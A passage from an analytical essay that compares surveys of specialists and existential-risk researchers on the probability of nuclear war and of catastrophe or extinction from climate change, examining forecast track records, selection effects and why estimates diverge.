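| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 0.2% |

(Williams and colleagues also give the PS21 result as 6.8% by 2030, without explaining the difference.)

The yearly risk of a war that kills millions is about a tenth of the risk that Lugar's respondents gave for any nuclear attack. An existential-risk researcher's estimate could therefore be higher or lower than that of "the experts", depending on the survey chosen. Careless quotation makes such comparisons even less reliable. A paper reproduced by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory cites Lugar's mean of 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although his question covered the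 whole world.

Specialists also disagree with one another. The middle half of their 2024 answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The median was 1% among the superforecasters who took the same survey and 10% among members of the public.

Newer surveys mostly don't ask for probabilities, so their percentages are shares of respondents. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40% of strategists and foresight experts expected another world war within ten years. Seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 12% chance that, within the next decade, a third world war would kill over a million people in a single year, with or without nuclear weapons. The Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *The nuclear factor in the Russian-Ukrainian war* (2025) surveyed 25 foreign policy experts in autumn 2025 and found that 20 thought Russian nuclear use against Ukraine unlikely or impossible.

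A commission of 37 experts convened by the *Lancet* put nuclear war and malicious use of AI at the top of its list of 17 threats to health. The headline of Benton (2026), *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, suggests extinction, but the article's wording is "humanity as we know it", which could mean something much less final.

Specialists may now think the risk is higher than the 2024 estimates suggest. Roberts (2026) reports in *A New Nuclear Age* that experts warn nuclear risk is at its highest in decades, after treaties limiting weapons expired.

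### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

No nuclear attack took place in the ten years after Lugar's survey. The four respondents who had answered 100% were wrong, but this is only weak evidence against the typical answer, as with the survey's forecast of a biological attack. The respondents also gave a median of 40% for a dirty bomb (ordinary explosives that scatter radioactive material) affecting a major part of a city, and that didn't happen either. If the two risks were independent, the medians implied a 48% chance that neither would happen.

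A blogger at Arms Control Wonk (2009) wrote, four years after the survey, that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the survey's five-year estimates to prove accurate. This criticism is too harsh, because the median five-year estimate of nuclear risk was 10%, and an event with a 10% chance should fail to occur nine times out of ten.

A higher estimate from the physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime adviser to the US government, looks much worse in hindsight. Arms Control Wonk (2007) reports that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, or perhaps 10%. The blogger objected that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over a decade, and suggested a yearly figure about ten times lower. The chance of getting through the following 19 years without an explosion would have been 1.4% at 20% a year and 68% at 2% a year, so the actual record is almost 50 times as likely under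 the blogger's figure. However, Garwin was forecasting only one year and may have expected the danger to fall.

In the XPT, nuclear experts gave a median probability of 2% that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and general existential-risk experts gave 3.3%. No such event occurred. The nuclear experts had given that outcome only 1.01 times the probability that the existential-risk experts had, so the result doesn't help in deciding which group to trust.

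### Is there a gap?

The XPT is the only study in which both kinds of expert answered the same nuclear questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives these medians, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Outcome | Nuclear experts | General existential-risk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people in one event by 2030 | 4.5% (4) | 9% (5) | 4% (37) |
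| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 8% (13) | 7.24% (15) | 4% (88) |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.55% (13) | 0.7% (14) | 0.074% (88) |

The general existential-risk experts' median estimate for nuclear use was twice the nuclear experts', but the two groups had only nine people in total, so the difference is almost meaningless. The specialists Lugar surveyed estimated a higher yearly risk than either group, though for a less deadly event.

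The nuclear experts' median for a catastrophe was slightly higher. A comparison with an older survey also shows no gap. Participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey gave a 10% chance that nuclear war would kill a billion people by 2100, which is 0.11% a year. The XPT's nuclear experts gave an 8% chance that it would kill about 800 million over a shorter period, which is also 0.11% a year.

However, the XPT's nuclear experts may be more pessimistic than their field, because the organisers recruited partly through existential-risk channels. Williams and colleagues' sample represents the field better. If the yearly risk its members estimated continued until 2100, the chance of a war that kills 10 million people would be about 17%. The XPT experts' 8% would be consistent with this only if nearly half of such wars killed at least 800 million people, which seems like a high share. The risk-focused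 community could therefore be somewhat more worried than the field about the very largest wars. Nobody has asked enough people in both groups the same question to find out.

Whether existential-risk researchers give higher estimates of extinction than nuclear experts depends on which researchers are compared. The general existential-risk experts' median was 1.3 times the nuclear experts', a difference far too small to detect with 27 people. Ord's 0.1% is less than a fifth of the nuclear experts' figure, even though it also covers permanent collapse. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results found this surprising, given the experts' links to effective altruism, the movement Ord helped to found.

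In the XPT, experts in other fields put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, as the nuclear experts did, but the probability of extinction at only 0.19%. Specialists in nuclear risk or in existential risk generally thought extinction about three or four times as likely as these experts did. Selection could explain the higher estimates in both groups. The extinction estimates can't be compared with those of the wider security field, because Williams and colleagues did not ask about extinction.

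### From war to extinction

Two groups can agree on the chance of war and still give very different estimates of extinction. Let *W* be the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, *N* the chance that such a war causes a severe nuclear winter, and *E* the chance that a severe winter kills everyone. If people can go extinct only through a severe winter, the chance of extinction is *W* × *N* × *E*. The chance of existential catastrophe also depends on *R*, the chance that any survivors never rebuild, and equals *W* × *N* × (*E* + (1 − *E*) × *R*). The numbers below are invented.

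| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| War that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 (*W*) | 8% | 8% |
| Such a war causes a severe winter (*N*) | 50% | 25% |
| A severe winter kills everyone (*E*) | 14% | 4% |
| Survivors never rebuild (*R*) | 20% | 2% |
| **Extinction** | 0.56% | 0.08% |
| **Existential catastrophe** | 1.2% | 0.12% |

Group A's estimates are seven times Group B's for extinction and about ten times Group B's for existential catastrophe. Group A's extinction estimate is close to the XPT nuclear experts', and Group B's estimate for existential catastrophe is close to Ord's. Ord could therefore agree with the nuclear experts about the chance of war but be more confident that the survivors would recover.

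In the XPT, the nuclear experts and the superforecasters also disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe, with the experts' median 7.4 times the superforecasters' for extinction but only twice as high for a catastrophe. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of their disagreement about extinction was over the chance of a catastrophe and two thirds over whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of that second chance: 7% for the nuclear experts, 10% for the general existential-risk experts and 2% for the superforecasters.

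The participants' written arguments support this reading. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Nobody can test the nuclear winter models, whose results depend on how many weapons explode, where and in what season. Sceptics about extinction pointed out that most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands. One team noted that most nuclear winter research seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the models had led them to campaign or the other way round.

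Nuclear winter also affects the 8% estimate, because a war might kill a tenth of humanity only if famine followed. The disagreement about war itself may therefore be even smaller than the gap between the XPT's catastrophe medians.

Multiplying several uncertain steps also produces huge disagreements among specialists. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 nuclear experts, country specialists and forecasters estimated the chance that an imagined crisis in 2029 would escalate, through five steps, to a nuclear strike on an American state. Giving each step a 10% chance produces an overall estimate of 1 in 100,000, while giving each step 1% produces 1 in 10 billion. In one scenario involving China, the highest and lowest estimates differed by twenty orders of magnitude. The study found no relationship between people's area of expertise and their estimates,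 but with disagreements that large within each profession, a study of this size could easily have missed one.

### Do people who have seen secrets give higher figures?

Governments have secret information about false alarms, war plans and the condition of their warning systems, so private information is at least as plausible an explanation here as it is at AI companies. It could raise an official's estimate by revealing an unreported near miss, or lower it by revealing an effective safeguard.

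Some of the best-known figures from insiders are very high. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists President Kennedy's guess of a 1 in 3 chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites, reported that American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in autumn 2022 if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson. Bunn gives the condition as a Ukrainian threat to Crimea instead. Russia withdrew from Kherson before any encirclement, so nobody can tell how accurate the forecast was.

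These figures are for moments of exceptional danger, so they can't be compared directly with a forecast for an ordinary decade. If a crisis as dangerous as Kennedy believed the Cuban missile crisis to be happened once every 60 years, it would add an average of about 0.6% a year to the risk, close to the 0.7% from Tetlock's experts in 1997. People also remember alarming estimates from insiders better than reassuring ones.

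Surveys offer a fairer test, and their limited evidence points the other way. In Williams and colleagues' study, specialists affiliated with governments tended to give lower estimates of the risk of nuclear catastrophe, while those at advocacy organisations tended to give higher ones. The differences were not statistically significant, and working with a government doesn't necessarily give someone access to secrets. Officials may also have professional reasons to believe that deterrence works, and campaigners to doubt it.

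Lugar's survey could have provided a better answer. He left out serving administration officials, but his respondents included R. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, and two former defence secretaries, Frank Carlucci and William Cohen. He published respondents' names but promised not to attribute individual answers. If the questionnaires survive, an archivist could compare the former officials' answers with the academics' without identifying anyone.

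## Climate change: climate scientists and the low estimates of existential-risk researchers

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over a century, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Many climate scientists call global warming a crisis and expect catastrophic effects in their lifetimes. The gap therefore appears to be reversed here, with the wider field more worried than the risk-focused community.

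The two groups have not answered the same question, though. No published survey appears to have asked a large sample of climate scientists how likely warming is to end civilisation or kill everyone. They have also done little research on the subject. *Climate change and the threat to civilization* criticises climate scientists for saying little about how warming could cause a collapse and leaving the matter mostly to journalists, philosophers and novelists.

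### What climate scientists have been asked

Three surveys since 2021 went to people who wrote reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. *Nature* ran the first, and Scientific American reprinted its article as *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021). *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, by Wynes, Davis and colleagues, reports the second, from late 2022. Carrington (2024) reported the third in the *Guardian*, and Plant Based News' *Hundreds Of Climate Scientists Predict Global Heating Of At Least 2.5C* gives the number of people invited.

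| Survey | Invited | Replied | Warming expected by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 2021 | 233 authors of the IPCC's physical science report | 92 (39%) | 60% expect at least 3°C |
| Wynes and colleagues, 2022 | 909 authors of reports since 2018 | 211 (23%) | Median best guess 2.7°C; median chance of reaching 3°C, 50% |
| *Guardian*, 2024 | 843 lead authors and review editors since 2018 | 380 (45%) | Nearly 80% expect at least 2.5°C, almost half at least 3°C |

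The *Guardian* asked respondents "How high above pre-industrial levels do you think average global temperature will rise" by 2100. The percentages from *Nature* and the *Guardian* are shares of respondents. Only Wynes and colleagues asked for a probability, so their survey is the best one to compare with the estimates of existential-risk researchers.

In the *Nature* survey, 88% of respondents called global warming a crisis, and more than 60% reported anxiety, grief or other distress over it. According to a blog post on the results, *Top climate scientists are sceptical that nations will rein in global warming* (jmason, 2021), 82% expected to see catastrophic impacts in their lifetimes. That figure is not directly comparable with the 1 in 1,000 estimate, because most people would call a flood that killed ten thousand people catastrophic, but it would be tens of thousands of times too small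 to count as a catastrophe in the XPT.

Individual climate scientists usually give reassuring answers when reporters ask them about human extinction. Adam Schlosser, deputy director of a climate research programme at MIT, called the chances "very low, if not zero" in MIT Climate Portal's *Will climate change drive humans extinct or destroy civilization?* (2023). He also ranked climate change well below nuclear war and pandemics as an existential risk. A scientist interviewed by Gizmodo thought extinction very unlikely in all but the most severe scenarios, but could easily imagine civilisation collapsing.

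Two interviews raise the possibility that existential-risk researchers are more pessimistic than climate scientists even about climate change, but they can't replace a survey. A participant in the online discussion *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* guessed that Ord's estimate of existential risk from climate change is much higher than the median expert's estimate of extinction risk would be.

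### Why existential-risk researchers give low figures

John Halstead made existential-risk researchers' most detailed case for a low estimate in a 2022 report, written as research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Nineteen experts vetted the report, according to the *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe, such as through war, is about 1 in 100,000. He struggled to get his estimate of the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

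His argument starts with physical limits. Halstead estimates that people could extract 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels, while some researchers had assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes remain. Burning all the extractable carbon would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable, would need carbon dioxide above 3,000 parts per million at the very least, and Halstead thinks there isn't enough fuel to reach that level. The Earth has also been more than 17°C hotter several times without losing all its life.

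In the economic models Halstead trusts most, which add up damage sector by sector, 4°C of warming does as much harm as losing about 5% of world output. In other models the loss is around 25%. He expects income per person to rise by several hundred per cent this century, so even the larger loss would leave people richer than today on average. If incomes would otherwise have quadrupled, a 25% loss would still leave them three times as high as today. He expects food per person to rise too, although warming would damage harvests and many people in poor countries could end up worse off than they are now.

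Halstead concedes that these models leave out tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and any lasting effect of warming on economic growth. He thinks neither is likely to outweigh the expected rise in living standards at plausible levels of warming.

War is the main indirect danger Halstead considers. Failed harvests could lead to civil conflict, which could lead to war between states. He finds it hard to see climate change as an important cause of a war between the United States and Russia or China. He thinks it could matter more between India and Pakistan, or India and China, but still less than other causes. He could not get the total indirect risk above 1 in 1,000, so his upper limit is the same as Ord's estimate. His best guess is a hundred times lower, well outside the factor of three that Ord allowed for error. It would therefore be misleading to quote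 either man's number as the community's view.

Low and high estimates may differ partly because some analysts count the risk that warming adds to AI, pandemics and war under climate change, while others count it under those other threats. If warming made every other risk in Ord's table 1% more likely, it would add about 0.17 percentage points to his total of 1 in 6, which is more than the 0.1% he assigns to climate change.

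Critics sometimes read low estimates as indifference. Émile Torres charged that the community's writings leave readers with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". A rebuttal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) points out that 80,000 Hours, one of the groups Torres named, says climate change could destabilise society and push millions into poverty. Halstead calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world, but he ranks it below AI and engineered viruses for anyone choosing what to work on next, partly because those get much less money and attention.

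### The case in "Climate Endgame"

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes. Luke Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and several of his co-authors are prominent climate and Earth system scientists, so the dispute is not simply between climate scientists and existential-risk researchers. In a later chapter, *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp asks whether ecological collapse as a whole could rival a nuclear war.

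*Climate Endgame* gives four reasons for concern:

- Climate change contributed to the fall of earlier societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- Several smaller shocks, such as crop failures, lost land and economic damage, could combine and bring down many countries' systems at once, as happened to banks in 2007–2008.
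- A hotter world would make it harder to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

Halstead's method captures the third reason least well, because he estimates each kind of damage and then asks whether it is large enough to end civilisation. Readers objected that he didn't mention cascading risks in his report. He replied that he did not see how analysing climate change in those terms would change his overall assessment.

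Kemp and colleagues support their case with projections of extreme heat and crop losses. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. Under fairly high emissions and population growth, around 2 billion would by 2070, many of them in states that are already fragile. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. But they give no probability of collapse or extinction, and one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) noted that the paper offers no answers or new data. The paper is a call for research, so it doesn't contradict an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

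Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study such scenarios but denied that the field neglects them. By their count, the most extreme emissions scenario accounted for about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent impact reports, though many researchers now consider it implausible. They also objected that the projection of 2 billion people assumes a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. They warned that exaggerated fears have done harm before, as when predictions of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisations.

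Kemp, Xu and colleagues rightly replied that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A study can use an extreme emissions scenario to predict wheat yields without considering whether governments would survive. Other critics had a different complaint. The University of Hamburg's blog post *Climate Endgame* traces much of the controversy to Kemp and colleagues' suggestion that attention to extinction could "help to galvanise action", which can make readers suspect that they chose the subject for its effect on the public.

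### How likely is 4°C?

Both groups have estimated future warming. Halstead thought 2.7°C was the most likely warming by 2100 under the policies of 2022, which matches the median best guess of the IPCC authors that autumn. He gave about a 5% chance of reaching 4°C. If his estimates follow a bell curve, they imply a 35% chance of reaching 3°C, compared with the IPCC authors' median of 50%. The odds differ by a factor of 1.9, far less than the factor of 8.1 between Bensinger's median and ESPAI's. Some of the difference between Halstead and the IPCC authors may come from his assumption about policy, since they could also allow for governments weakening their policies.

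The newest projections fall between the two. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) analyses the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC reports.

| | Assumption about policy | 3°C by 2100 | 4°C by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC authors, 2022 (median) | None | 50% | Not asked |
| Halstead, 2022 | Policies of 2022 continue | About 35% (implied) | 5% |
| Hausfather, 2026 | Policies of 2025 continue | About 43% (implied) | 3% |
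| Hausfather, 2026 | Governments roll policies back | About 67% (implied) | About 15% (implied) |

These scenarios settle part of the argument over *Climate Endgame*. The highest reaches 3.3°C in 2100, while the extreme scenario that Burgess and colleagues criticised reaches 4.7°C in the same model. The scenario behind the projection of 2 billion people reaches 3.7°C, so Burgess and colleagues were right that it was too high. But it reaches 2.8°C around 2070, which is about the temperature that current policies lead to by 2100. The heat that Kemp and colleagues mapped is therefore still plausible about thirty years later than they showed it, though fewer people may live in the affected areas.

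Their label "extreme climate change" also causes confusion, because they define it as 3°C or more by 2100, which the typical IPCC author considers as likely as not. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke objects to their claim that the world is on track for as much as 3.9°C. Hausfather's range for current policies also ends at 3.9°C, but only one model run in twenty goes higher.

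The time limit matters more than any of this. Hausfather puts the chance of 4°C by 2150 at 25% if current policies continue, eight times the chance by 2100. *Even moderate CO2 emissions could lead to 7°C of warming by 2200* (Le Page, 2025) describes a model with a 1 in 10 chance of 7°C in about 200 years under moderate emissions. Halstead associates that much warming with burning all the fossil fuel people can extract. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, 4°C can't be ruled out even this century, because the climate may be more sensitive than the best estimate.

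### What would 4°C do?

Suppose for simplicity that climate change can cause an existential catastrophe only if warming reaches 4°C, and that this has a 5% chance of happening. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 then implies a 1 in 50 chance of existential catastrophe if warming reaches 4°C, while Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 implies a 1 in 5,000 chance. Changing the chance of 4°C from 5% to 3% or 15% would change either estimate by at most a factor of three, so nearly all of the hundredfold difference between them comes from differing views of what would happen to people at that level of warming.

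Researchers can't answer that question with climate models. Physics gives a decent range for the temperature, and crop models give a rougher one for harvests, but whether failed harvests bring down governments depends on trade, aid, policing and luck. Kemp and colleagues and Halstead both mention simulations in which low clouds break up and add about 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues say carbon dioxide could approach the necessary level by the end of the century, while Halstead says it is now hard to find a plausible path there. The new scenarios support Halstead's view, since the highest has only half the cumulative emissions of its predecessor.

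Halstead also reads the fossil record differently from Kemp and colleagues. Four of the five mass extinctions happened before the Cretaceous period began, 145 million years ago. Halstead notes that hot periods since then have not brought ecological disaster, and discusses a theory that attributes the difference to ecological and geographical conditions found only in the earlier periods. Kemp and colleagues stress that carbon is now entering the air at a rate without geological precedent. If extinctions depend on that rate, the lack of disasters in later hot periods is less reassuring about current warming.

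Climate scientists and existential-risk researchers roughly agree about temperature and differ mostly in what they mean by the worst case. A climate scientist who expects hundreds of millions of people to lose their homes can call that a catastrophe and still think the chance of extinction is close to zero. Ord and Halstead could accept the same forecast. The two groups are most likely to disagree about the risk of an outcome between these two, the collapse of civilisation, but nobody has collected climate scientists' estimates of that risk.

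### What the low figures say about selection

Existential-risk researchers do not rate every danger high. Ord considers AI a hundred times as dangerous as climate change, and Halstead wrote hundreds of pages arguing that climate change poses less risk than much of the public assumes. This counts against the simplest selection explanation, that the community just attracts people who are pessimistic about everything.

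The low climate estimates don't rule out general pessimism, because an estimate can be low compared with the one for AI and still be too high. Suppose general pessimism multiplied all of a person's odds by 8.1, the size of the gap on AI. Someone who would otherwise put the climate risk at 1 in 8,000 would put it at about 1 in 1,000, still far below AI. If the typical climate scientist would say 1 in 10,000, Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times the field's, a slightly larger gap than the one on AI. Until someone surveys climate scientists, the low climate estimates show only that existential-risk researchers consider some dangers less likely than others.

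Selection by cause could produce low climate figures too. People who fear climate change most can become climate scientists, engineers or campaigners, and tens of millions of others share their concern, whereas someone who feared AI in 2010 had only a handful of small institutes to join. In the earlier example, where people weigh three dangers and work on the one they rate highest, those who choose AI have a median estimate of 27% for AI, but their median for each of the other two dangers falls from 5% to 2%. The low climate estimates of a community formed this way would look like informed judgement even if no one in it had studied the subject.

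The same sorting should make climate scientists more worried than average about the climate. Two thirds of the respondents to *Nature*'s survey engage in climate advocacy, though nobody recorded what they believed before they entered the field. There are also hints of sorting within the field. Among the IPCC authors, specialists in the impacts of warming gave a median chance of 60% for 3°C, and specialists in cutting emissions gave 40%. In the *Guardian*'s survey, 52% of respondents under 50 expected at least 3°C, compared with 38% of older ones. Expertise or experience could explain both differences just as well. Wynes and colleagues had predicted the first difference, partly reasoning that people who study solutions know more about how fast those solutions are improving.

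Other pressures encourage understatement. Kemp and colleagues say climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", and the IPCC works by consensus, which discourages extreme statements.

Climate scientists' alarm has not visibly distorted their temperature forecasts. Their median forecast of 2.7°C of warming matched an independent projection from existing policies, although many of them will have known that projection and may have repeated it. However, their median date for the world to stop adding carbon dioxide to the air was 2075, which fits about 2°C of warming better than 2.7°C. Wynes and colleagues suggest that the emissions question's hopeful wording may have drawn more hopeful answers.

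IPCC authors who expected unusually high or low warming tended to think that their colleagues agreed with them. The correlation between their own estimates of the chance of 3°C and their guesses at the average estimate was 0.72, even though they had a shared literature and decades of published projections. Existential-risk researchers, a smaller community working on dangers that have no such record, are probably no better at judging how typical their views are.
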